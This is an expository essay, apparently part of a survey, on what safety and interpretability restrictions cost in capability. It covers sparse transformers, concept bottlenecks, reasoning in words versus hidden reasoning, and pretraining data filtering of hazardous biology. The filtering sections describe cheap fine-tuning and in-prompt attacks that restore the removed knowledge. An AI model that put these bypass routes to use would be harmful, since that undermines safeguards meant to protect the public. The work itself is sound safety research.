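A restriction causes almost no loss of capability if it is true of the world, as rotational symmetry is for molecules, or if noise hides most of what it excludes, as in the recidivism records. Otherwise the loss can be large. Finzi and colleagues also applied a convolutional network to ordinary tables, treating neighbouring columns as if they were neighbouring pixels. On a table of buildings' energy use, the network's average squared error was 1.34, against 0.39 for an unstructured network, though results varied a lot between runs.

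Some rules for physical machines nearly meet the first condition. A limit that stops an aircraft controller from overloading the wings, like AlphaZero's ban on illegal moves, excludes almost nothing useful. But the limit has to match what the wings can bear, because a large safety margin also excludes manoeuvres that would have worked.

Removing dangerous knowledge, unlike building in a correct symmetry, stops a model from representing things that are true. Developers remove facts about viruses *because* they are true and would work if someone used them. Noise doesn't hide the loss either, since many questions in virology have definite answers that a filtered model will get wrong. Customers lose little from the restriction only if they never ask those questions.

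Requiring a model to be readable meets the noise condition for some decisions about bail or credit. With 200 defendants, for example, noise can hide a two-point difference between models. Language models are a harder case. Most of their loss is unavoidable because text is very unpredictable, but developers train on trillions of tokens, which is enough to detect much smaller differences, and they spend enormous sums to reduce the avoidable part.

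## What does it cost to make a language model that people can read?

Simple rules matched opaque models on noisy records about defendants, but nobody has found a short list of rules that can write an essay or a computer program. Researchers who want a readable language model therefore keep the neural network and restrict part of it. They can limit the number of connections, make its predictions pass through named concepts, or require it to reason in text.

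An ordinary language model is hard to read because most of the small units inside it, called neurons, respond to many unrelated things. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers can try to untangle the concepts after training, but they can't easily tell whether the network uses the patterns they find or whether their own method produced them. The alternative is to train a network that is less tangled from the start.

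### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed nearly all the connections in Transformers while training them on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the share they kept over roughly the first half of training, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could return, because training still computed an update for every weight, and a big enough update put it back among the largest.

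Limiting a network's connections is a hard restriction because the network can't represent any function that needs more connections than the limit. But developers can expand the range of functions it can represent without adding connections. They can make the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, so there are more places for those weights. Gao and colleagues found that widening a network this way made it both more capable and easier to read.

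Their clearest example is a circuit that closes quotation marks. A Python programmer can open a string with a single or a double quotation mark but has to close it with the same kind. The network does this in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. Several layers later, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position. A positive value makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

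The whole circuit has 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to look through. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each circuit they explained.

Reading another circuit makes it possible to predict one of the model's mistakes. To close a list inside a list, the model has to write two brackets instead of one. To choose between them, it averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. In a simplified version, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction and confirmed it. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

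For a broader measure, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks of this sort and searched each model for the smallest circuit that could do each one. Circuits in the sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, or *dense*, model with the same loss on its training text. Removing only the circuit for a task badly damaged performance on that task, which is good evidence that the model relies on the circuit. Results were messier on the harder tasks. Part of the bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt anyone could have traced it without knowing the task in advance.

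### Where the factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Some of this is because modern AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are too scattered to form blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the general-purpose circuits that can handle scattered weights perform about 60 trillion.

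A network that keeps 1 weight in 1,000 needs only a thousandth of the multiplications. Even if each one takes 16 times as long, the network could run up to 60 times faster than when the chip also multiplies all the zeros. Moving the data would reduce that gain, but better software could probably remove much of the extra time it takes to *run* a sparse model.

Training is harder to speed up. Each training step has three multiplications of about equal size, which compute the network's output, pass the error back through the layers, and work out how each weight should change. The first two can skip weights that are zero, but the third has to include them because the method uses their proposed changes to decide which missing weights to restore. Skipping zeros therefore cuts the work by at most two-thirds. If the estimate of 100 to 1,000 includes multiplying by zero, skipping zeros would lower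 it to about 33 to 333 at best. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating the third multiplication or doing it less often, but they had not made this work.

The rest of the cost comes from the training method and from the restriction itself. Many neurons in the sparse models stop contributing during training, which better methods might fix. When the total size is fixed, the restriction itself makes predictions worse as more weights are removed. Gao and colleagues don't give separate figures for each part.

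They do argue that the hardware inefficiency will never disappear completely. A chip designed for sparse networks would need extra space for wires to connect any weight to any arithmetic unit, so it would fit fewer arithmetic units than a chip designed for blocks. They therefore think weight-sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also had trouble keeping their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even so, they would like to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3 (2020). At their estimated multiplier, training one model at that level would take as much compute as training GPT-3 100 to 1,000 times.

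Their other proposal leaves the capable model unrestricted. They train a sparse model and a set of *bridges* alongside an existing dense model. The bridges are simple maps that translate each model's internal state into the other's at every layer. In a test on two small models, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change across the bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. With bridges, a developer would pay for the sparse model as a research tool, and the product would lose no capability. But the developer would also give up the main benefit of a hard restriction, because the product could still compute things that the sparse model can't represent.

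Work in 2026 has mostly made the restriction milder or applied it to part of a network. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained networks with about 416 million weights to suggest steps in mathematical proofs, and set between 25% and 90% of the weights to zero. Even the sparsest network kept 10% of its weights, 100 times the share kept in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a design by Drori that joins a sparse core to a dense output stage and loses less capability than a fully sparse network.

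Developers can also make a finished model sparse instead of training a new one from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention, aiming to keep the model's performance. In GPT-2, the surviving links matched only 5–10% of the strongest links in the original model, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched attention heads. The training that made the model sparse had largely reorganised the network, so someone who reads the sparse version learns much more about that version than about the original.

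### Limiting activity instead of connections

Another restriction, which reduces capability less, limits how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories. In each layer of their main model, only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons can pass anything on. To test readability, they had another language model describe each neuron from the passages that activate it most, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing.

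To match that dense model, the sparse one needed eight times as many neurons per layer. Each layer had about 5.7 times as many weights in total, because the number of attention weights stayed the same. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so training the sparse one takes about 6 times as much compute if the chip processes every neuron, and less if it skips some of the work for inactive ones. Korznikov and colleagues also fitted a formula to 35 models. It implies that a model with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to compensate.

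Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea on larger models in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. In every layer, they force the network's internal state through a small number of active features chosen from a very large fixed dictionary. Storing and fetching such a dictionary would normally be too slow, so the chip uses a formula to compute each entry as needed. They estimate that a 1.3-billion-parameter model of this kind costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an equally capable dense one.

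| Model size | Text for the restricted model | Text for a dense model with about the same loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 million parameters | 20 billion tokens | 2.13 billion tokens | 9.4 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 20 billion tokens | 3.0 billion tokens | 6.7 |

The ratio falls as the models get larger, but this is weak evidence that the multiplier is shrinking. The larger dense model was trained on only 2.3 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that a smaller dense model trained on more text would have reached the same loss with about two-thirds of the computing power. Comparing against that model would raise the estimate from 8–14 to roughly 12–21.

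Mack and colleagues also conclude that their restriction puts no obvious ceiling on capability, because the restricted models match the dense ones, but those dense models had very little training. If a restriction slightly raised the lowest achievable loss, the effect would be almost undetectable at this stage and would matter only for much better models.

### Predictions that pass through named concepts

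A *concept bottleneck* makes a network describe its input in terms people have chosen, then base its answer only on that description. A bird classifier, for example, might first have to identify wing colour and beak shape. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strict bottlenecks often reduce accuracy because they discard useful information that the chosen concepts leave out.

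Researchers have also applied the idea to language. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lists systems that classify text through concepts, and mentions Concept Bottleneck LLMs (Sun and colleagues, 2025), which use concepts to classify text or control what a larger model writes. The most ambitious attempt is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, using concepts from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

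At each position in a text, a language model computes a *hidden state*, a list of numbers from which it predicts a token. Steerling-8B's hidden state $h$ has 4,096 numbers. The model splits it into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

The part $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts. An automatic system produced the names by tagging millions of documents. The part $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learned. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever these two parts leave out. The model computes each possible token's score with a linear formula, so the score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. If the named concepts contribute 3 points to the score of "mortgage", the unnamed ones 1 point and the remainder −0.5, the total is 3.5, and a reader can look up which named concepts supplied the 3 points.

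Because $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. Steerling-8B can therefore make any prediction that the same network could make without concepts, so it has a soft preference for using them rather than a hard restriction. Randomly removing $\varepsilon$ during training encourages this preference. After the main stages of training, the named and unnamed concepts together accounted for about 88% of the size of the contributions to the model's predictions.

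Madsen and colleagues also tried the strict version, without $\varepsilon$, on a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Its loss was higher throughout training than that of the model that kept $\varepsilon$. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four ways to continue a passage, the strict model's score levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the other model. Random guessing gives 25%, so removing $\varepsilon$ eliminated nearly half of the advantage over chance. The strict model still had its unnamed concepts, and a model restricted to the named ones would presumably do worse.

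For the soft version, Madsen and colleagues report "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". They trained models with and without concepts, using different amounts of computing power, and fitted scaling laws to both. Loss fell faster with computing power in the models with concepts, and the fitted floor was lower, at 1.19 compared with 1.86 for conventional models that write from left to right. Madsen and colleagues explain the faster fall by the list of concepts, which has the same length at every model size. It makes up 89% of the smallest model and 4% of Steerling-8B, so it handicaps the small models most and exaggerates the improvement with scale. This explanation is more likely than the literal reading of the fits, that adding concepts eventually makes a model better. The uncertainty ranges for the two floors also overlap slightly. The fits show no growing penalty,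 but they can't rule one out.

Comparisons with other models of similar size don't settle the matter either. The two columns use different sets of tests:

| Model | Average score before instruction training | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

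Steerling-8B did well before instruction training for the computing power it used, since every other model here used 2 to 16 times as much. It fell much further behind the three best models after instruction training. The concepts may not be the reason, because Steerling-8B also fills in blocks of masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right, its training text contained little mathematics or code, and its developers say they masked too much of the text late in the main training run. A model of the same size with the same training but no concepts would show how much the concepts reduce performance. Madsen and colleagues made that comparison only at smaller sizes.

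An example shows why the strict version could reduce capability so much more. Suppose the list contains a concept for European capitals but none for individual countries, and the model may use only the listed concepts. The part of the model that predicts the next word then gets the same input for "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". If the prompts are equally common, the best it can do is give "Paris" and "Rome" a probability of one-half each, which adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss on that word. A larger network or more training text would not reduce this added loss.

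The damage depends on how often this happens. If 3 tokens in 100 have such an ambiguity, the lowest achievable loss rises by about 0.02, which in the earlier scaling example had little effect at any realistic budget. If it affects 3 in 10, the floor rises by about 0.2, and in that example no amount of computing power was enough to keep up. Developers can lower the floor by adding concepts, so the size and quality of the list matter more than the size of the network. (The floor also falls if the network learns to pass extra information through a named concept, but then the name no longer describes what the concept does.)

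### Reasoning in words

Many language models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. People can read these steps, but having to write them limits the model because of how a Transformer computes. Steerling-8B has 32 layers, so it performs 32 stages of calculation in a row on each pass. In an ordinary model that writes one token at a time, later tokens can use what each layer computed for earlier ones, but only in the layers above it. The last layer's result can get back to the first layer only as the token the model writes. A calculation that needs 100 stages in a row therefore takes at least four passes through a 32-layer model, and the model has to put its progress into words between passes.

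A token can hold far less information than a hidden state. With a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens, like Steerling-8B's, one token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}281 \approx 16.6$ bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. In practice, many of the bits in a hidden state are probably noise, and most tokens carry far less than 16.6 bits because text is predictable. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, the average is about 2.8 bits per token.

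This ratio greatly overstates how much a model loses by reasoning in words, because many intermediate results are small. A subtotal below 1,000 needs only 10 bits. Words work less well when a model has to track many possibilities at once, such as 20 partial routes through a maze, because it must either list them all or choose one too early.

To find out how much the restriction reduces capability, researchers have let models reason without words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that feeds a model's last hidden state back into its first layer as if it were the next token. Hao and colleagues started with a GPT-2 model that reasoned in words and replaced its written steps with hidden ones a few at a time. On a set of school math problems, the model that used words got 42.9% right and Coconut got 34.1%, although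 Coconut used about 8 tokens or hidden steps per problem instead of 25. On logic puzzles that require planning, Coconut scored 97.0% and the model that used words scored 77.5%.

Most of the gain on the puzzles came from the gradual training schedule, so it is weak evidence that hidden reasoning is better for planning. Hao and colleagues also trained a version on the same schedule with blank placeholder tokens in place of the hidden states, and it scored 96.6% on the puzzles. On the mathematics problems the placeholder version scored only 24.1%, so the hidden states helped there, though less than words did. A successor, CODI (Shen and colleagues, 2025), matched written reasoning on the same mathematics problems with about a third as many steps, again with a model the size of GPT-2.

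Recurrent-depth models repeat some of their layers before writing each token. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Its scores rose with more repetitions, especially in mathematics, and levelled off sooner on easier tests. Such a model can do more calculation without writing more text, so the extra steps leave no text for people to read.

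Reasoning in words is easier to train, which partly makes up for the low capacity of words. When a model learns from a written solution, all the tokens are known in advance, so the chip can process them at once. With hidden reasoning, each step depends on the result of the one before, so the chip has to compute the steps in order. People have also written vast numbers of worked solutions, but nobody can supply examples of good hidden states. Two influential reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025), both reasoned in written tokens. Their developers chose words because that was the best-performing method they had, so at that time the restriction reduced the models' capability little, if at all.

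### How the three costs grow

Limiting the number of connections in a model multiplies the computing power it needs by 100 to 1,000. The limit probably doesn't raise the lowest error a model can reach, since a developer can get around it by widening the network. All the evidence comes from networks far smaller than those in commercial use, and nobody has measured whether the multiplier stays the same in larger ones. Limiting activity follows the same pattern, but with multipliers of about 6 to 20.

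Of the three, named concepts are the most likely to raise the loss floor. Steerling-8B avoids this by keeping a channel that nobody can read, so it loses little capability, but only because it drops the hard part of the restriction. A developer who wants to guarantee that every prediction comes from named concepts would have to close that channel, and the experiment with the smaller model suggests that doing so would substantially reduce capability.

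Reasoning in words looks most like a constant multiplier on the number of steps, because a model with enough tokens can write down anything that language can express. In the experiments on small models, reasoning in words took about three times as many steps as hidden reasoning and was at least as accurate on mathematics. The multiplier could grow if training methods for hidden reasoning improve, or if harder problems depend on intermediate results that are awkward to put into words. This restriction also makes less of the model readable than the others do, because the computation between tokens stays hidden.

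## What does it cost to keep a field of knowledge out of a model?

Data filtering removes chosen material from the text a network learns from, whereas limiting the network's connections or concepts changes how it computes everything. A developer who filters out virology hopes the model will lose only virology. In experiments with models of up to about 7 billion parameters, filtering barely affects performance on distant subjects but makes it somewhat worse on neighbouring ones. The loss is large for users who need the removed field.

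### How filtering works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Label the corpus. People or a capable model mark a sample of documents as inside or outside the target field, and a small classifier trained on that sample scores all the rest.
2. Set a threshold score, above which a document counts as part of the field.
3. Remove every document above the threshold, and usually add other text so that training stays the same length.
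4. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
5. Test it on the target field and on everything else, ideally against a twin that learned from the full corpus.

The threshold matters because classifiers make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a biology filter that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus of a million are hazardous. At those rates, a filter would remove 9,800 of them and miss 200, and it would also remove about 12,500 harmless documents. A higher threshold would remove fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones.

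Filtering restricts what training finds but leaves the hypothesis class unchanged. If no document gives the incubation period of a disease, a model gets the same loss on that corpus whether it has the period right or wrong. Models can sometimes infer a fact that their training text never states, which weakens the restriction. In learning theory terms, filtering leaves the approximation error unchanged but keeps the estimation error high for the filtered field, because the number of examples there stays near zero however large the corpus grows.

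### Deep Ignorance

In one of the largest public experiments, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to keep out biology that could help someone cause an epidemic, and used related but harmless knowledge as a stand-in. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific papers, and any document with at least two of these terms became a candidate for removal. The candidates made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

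The strict filter removed every candidate document. A milder version differed only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, where a classifier checked each candidate and kept nearly half. O'Brien and colleagues screened more than 400 million documents, but filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, against 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had a minor effect on general tests, which included high-school and college biology.

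Those general results come from models with modest abilities. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard biology test, and none of their models could compete with the best open models of the same size. A small loss in advanced science might not show up at that level.

The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on the relevant biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of the knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguard used for comparison.

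Still, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the chip time for one such attack costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since the harmless stand-in papers and test questions alone cost more than $200,000 to assemble.

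Supplying the facts in the prompt was even easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. Filtered models performed well when given the abstract, as did the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented the filtered models from doing so. No combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

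### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard an entire article about growing lettuce indoors, even if only one sentence is about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford compared this approach with filtering individual tokens. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version of the method, the model still sees the flagged tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaces them.

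They chose medicine as the field to remove and biology as a related field to keep. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. At the largest size, removing documents left the model about as good at predicting medical text as a model trained on unfiltered text with a thirtieth of the computing power. Removing tokens produced the 7,000-fold slowdown mentioned earlier.

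These factors can be converted to model sizes, because the computing power needed grows with the square of model size when developers increase size and data together. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter model performed like an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters after document filtering, and like one with about 22 million after token filtering. The 22 million figure is rough. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters and would have used about 870 times less computing power than the largest, so the factor of 7,000 probably relies on extending the baseline curve beyond the models in the study.

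The exam results don't depend on that curve. After further training to answer questions, the filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. In free-form answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss on multiple-choice tests of other sciences and of subjects outside science.

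Token filtering didn't make the model harder to control, although a model without medical knowledge might be expected to miss some of the medical questions it is supposed to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The version with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at similar rates.

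### What happens to neighbouring subjects

Removing medicine did slightly reduce ability in biology. Rathi and Radford varied the threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. Stricter thresholds reduced medical ability more but also reduced biology ability more, and the strictest lowered performance on everything. At any given level of medical ability, token filtering preserved more biology ability than document filtering.

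Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found the same trade-off at Anthropic when they filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At a threshold that caused no significant loss on harmless tests, accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. A stricter filter would have removed more, but it would also have weakened the model's harmless knowledge, mainly of ordinary chemistry and biology.

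In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model scored much closer to chance. They removed a larger share of the text and chose it less carefully, and their harder test was less open to clever guessing, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that filtering barely reduces a model's other capabilities should explain why the result at Anthropic was so much weaker.

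Shilov and colleagues found that removing a field from a model's training data does less damage to subjects less related to it. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia without its biology articles. The model became worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, but slightly better at culture, geography and history, because computing power that would have gone to biology went to other subjects. When they also removed the medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles, to catch any biology they contained, the model became even worse at those three subjects.

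The best evidence on whether the loss in capability grows with model size comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They removed specialised fields such as virology and nuclear physics from models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At 800 million parameters, a filtered model was as good on the remaining general text as the unfiltered model was 99% of the way through its training, a compute multiplier of about 1.01. This small gap did not widen with model size, but the gap on the removed fields did.

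Roland and colleagues suggest that the gap widens because filtering removes facts that appear only in the specialised literature, which a larger model would otherwise learn. A small model loses less because it mostly learns how language works in general, and it can pick that up from any text.

The pattern also holds outside language. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict protein sequences, and removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of the entries, from the training data. Performance on other proteins barely changed. They also tested how well the models predict the effects of mutations, this time keeping the non-viral relatives in the training data. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. They trained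 each model only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for less than $80, even at the largest size, but slightly reduced performance on other proteins.

### When unfiltered data win

Developers also filter for quality, to remove spam, fragments and repetitive pages, and here the results are the opposite. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from a public web crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept 50.4% of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, for as many passes as their budget allowed.

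At 15 million parameters, models trained on text from four of the five filters did better than models trained on the raw text, which seemed unlikely ever to catch up. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the raw text overtook those trained with any of the five filters, given enough training, and larger models did so sooner.

Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added junk. Documents with their words in random order hurt a small model, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without them. The exception was when they outnumbered the real text eight to one, and even then the model was still improving. "Paris" and "France" still appear together in a shuffled page, and a large enough model can use that.

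The larger a collection of text, the larger a model must be before it does better with the raw text than with a filtered version. From samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full crawl, at 240 trillion tokens, would give better results than one widely used filter above about $10^{30}$ operations. That is some 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs, around $5 \times 10^{26}$. They cite a forecast that runs will reach $10^{29}$ by 2030, and they expect quality filters to remain useful until enough computing power is available. They see this as another case of Sutton's lesson about hand-designed methods, but their estimate extrapolates to a collection 24,000 times larger than any they trained on.

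### What carries over to safety filters

A quality filter probably loses at high budgets because it throws away so much. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of the difference. Its data term is proportional to $D^{-0.37}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens, and for Chinchilla itself it comes to about 0.075. Keeping 2.1% of the text, without repeating any, multiplies the term by

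$$0.021^{-0.37} \approx 4.2,$$

which adds about 0.24 to the loss. Removing 8%, as the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* did, multiplies it by $0.92^{-0.37} \approx 1.03$ and adds about 0.002. Removing 1% adds about 0.0003. The formula ignores differences in quality, but quality can hardly close a gap of that size. A developer can also replace the missing 8% with other text, as O'Brien and colleagues did by going over some of theirs a second time. The finding about quality filters therefore gives little reason to expect a safety filter to hold back a model's general ability.

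The finding applies fully within the removed field, because large models learn from almost anything informative and the deleted documents were the most informative ones about that field. Rathi and Radford infer a lower exponent for medical text, but their results could instead reflect a higher loss floor, which would look similar over the range they tested. Either way, a developer can't make up for the missing text with any reasonable amount of extra computing power. A safety filter is meant to cause this loss of capability, which is also its drawback.

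The junk experiment gives some reason to doubt filtering, because a large model that can learn from shuffled pages may also learn from the few documents a filter misses. The filter in the earlier example left 200 documents out of 10,000, and in a corpus a hundred times larger it would leave 20,000. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might follow a U-shaped curve, working better as models grow and then worse once they can learn a field from a handful of examples. They call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and no published experiment shows which side of the curve they are on.

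### Knowledge that defenders need too

Much of the knowledge that worries safety researchers has ordinary uses. Vaccine developers need virology, and people who repair a software flaw have to understand how an attacker would exploit it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit abilities as closely linked as offensive hacking and defensive security. Roland and colleagues removed research papers on cybersecurity, but their models still learned from a large amount of code. A model that understands code well enough to fix it has most of what it needs to find weak points in it, and filtering out that code would also remove the model's ability to program.

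*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that filtering works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no special knowledge and can emerge from almost any text.

Critics of filtering, some of them at frontier companies, argue that a narrow filter leaves the model with most of its dangerous ability, while a filter broad enough to be effective would make it much less useful to scientists. They add that models increasingly look things up instead of relying on memory. The weak result at Anthropic supports the claim about narrow filters, and the open-book test supports the one about looking things up. The claim about broad filters is harder to judge, because the public experiments measured general biology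 with exam questions, not with the work biologists would want a model to do.

Supporters reply that few users need the missing field. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to vetted users. The developer could make the second by training the first further on the omitted text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer could instead give trusted users' models access to a database of the missing material. A filtered model's ability to use facts in the prompt is then an advantage, provided the developer keeps control of the weights.

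*Gradient routing* offers another way to get two models from one training run. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the sensitive field and steers what the model learns from sensitive text into that part. Deleting the reserved part afterwards leaves a model much like one that never saw the text. In Roland and colleagues' version, each layer has a core and several small modules, one for each field:

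$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the layer's input and output, $E_i$ is the module for field $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the user is allowed access to that field and 0 if not. With four sensitive fields, one training run produced five models, each with at most one of the fields. Filtering would have taken five runs.

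Gradient routing also works better than filtering when labels are bad. When half the training data had no labels, the filtered model was as good on the fields meant to be removed as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training. With gradient routing, the figure was 60%. Once a module specialises in virology, unlabelled virology text seems to change that module more than the core. Shilov and colleagues tested a variant on Wikipedia and found that it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 or 6%. Neither version solves the problem of intertwined abilities, because a module can't isolate the part of a skill that only attackers use.

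### What developers do in 2026

Filtering for safety is common, but developers reveal little about it. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier companies do some basic filtering. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in the documentation for the open-weight model it released that year, said it had filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mention filtering had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

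Developers of biological models have been more open to filtering training data, which Maiwald and colleagues describe as the preferred safeguard in that field. Evo 2, which models DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The models perform worse on viruses as a result, but many of their users may not need that capability.

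Researchers from Anthropic helped write several of the studies above, including both on gradient routing, so the company is interested in such methods, but this doesn't show that its commercial models use them. Roland and colleagues warn that their method adds complexity that frontier developers may prefer to avoid. A company that keeps its weights private can also screen requests and answers, and can change those screens without training a new model. A company that publishes its weights can't rely on such screens, and filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards it has that last beyond a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies have begun to treat filtering as a robust solution, when attackers can still fine-tune the model or put the missing facts in the prompt.

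## Could a useful AI be built that does not model people?

Filtering can keep virology out of a language model because most of it appears in a small share of documents. Some safety researchers have proposed leaving out a much larger subject, the human mind. An AI without detailed knowledge of how people think would find it hard to deceive them, but also hard to work out what they want.

### Two versions of the proposal

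Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described one version of such an AI on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. His article *Behaviorist genie* uses "genie" for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie can be extremely good with material objects and technology, but it is allowed to model minds only with a class of models that its developers have approved in advance (a *whitelist*). The name comes from behaviourism, a school of psychology that described what people do without discussing their inner mental states.

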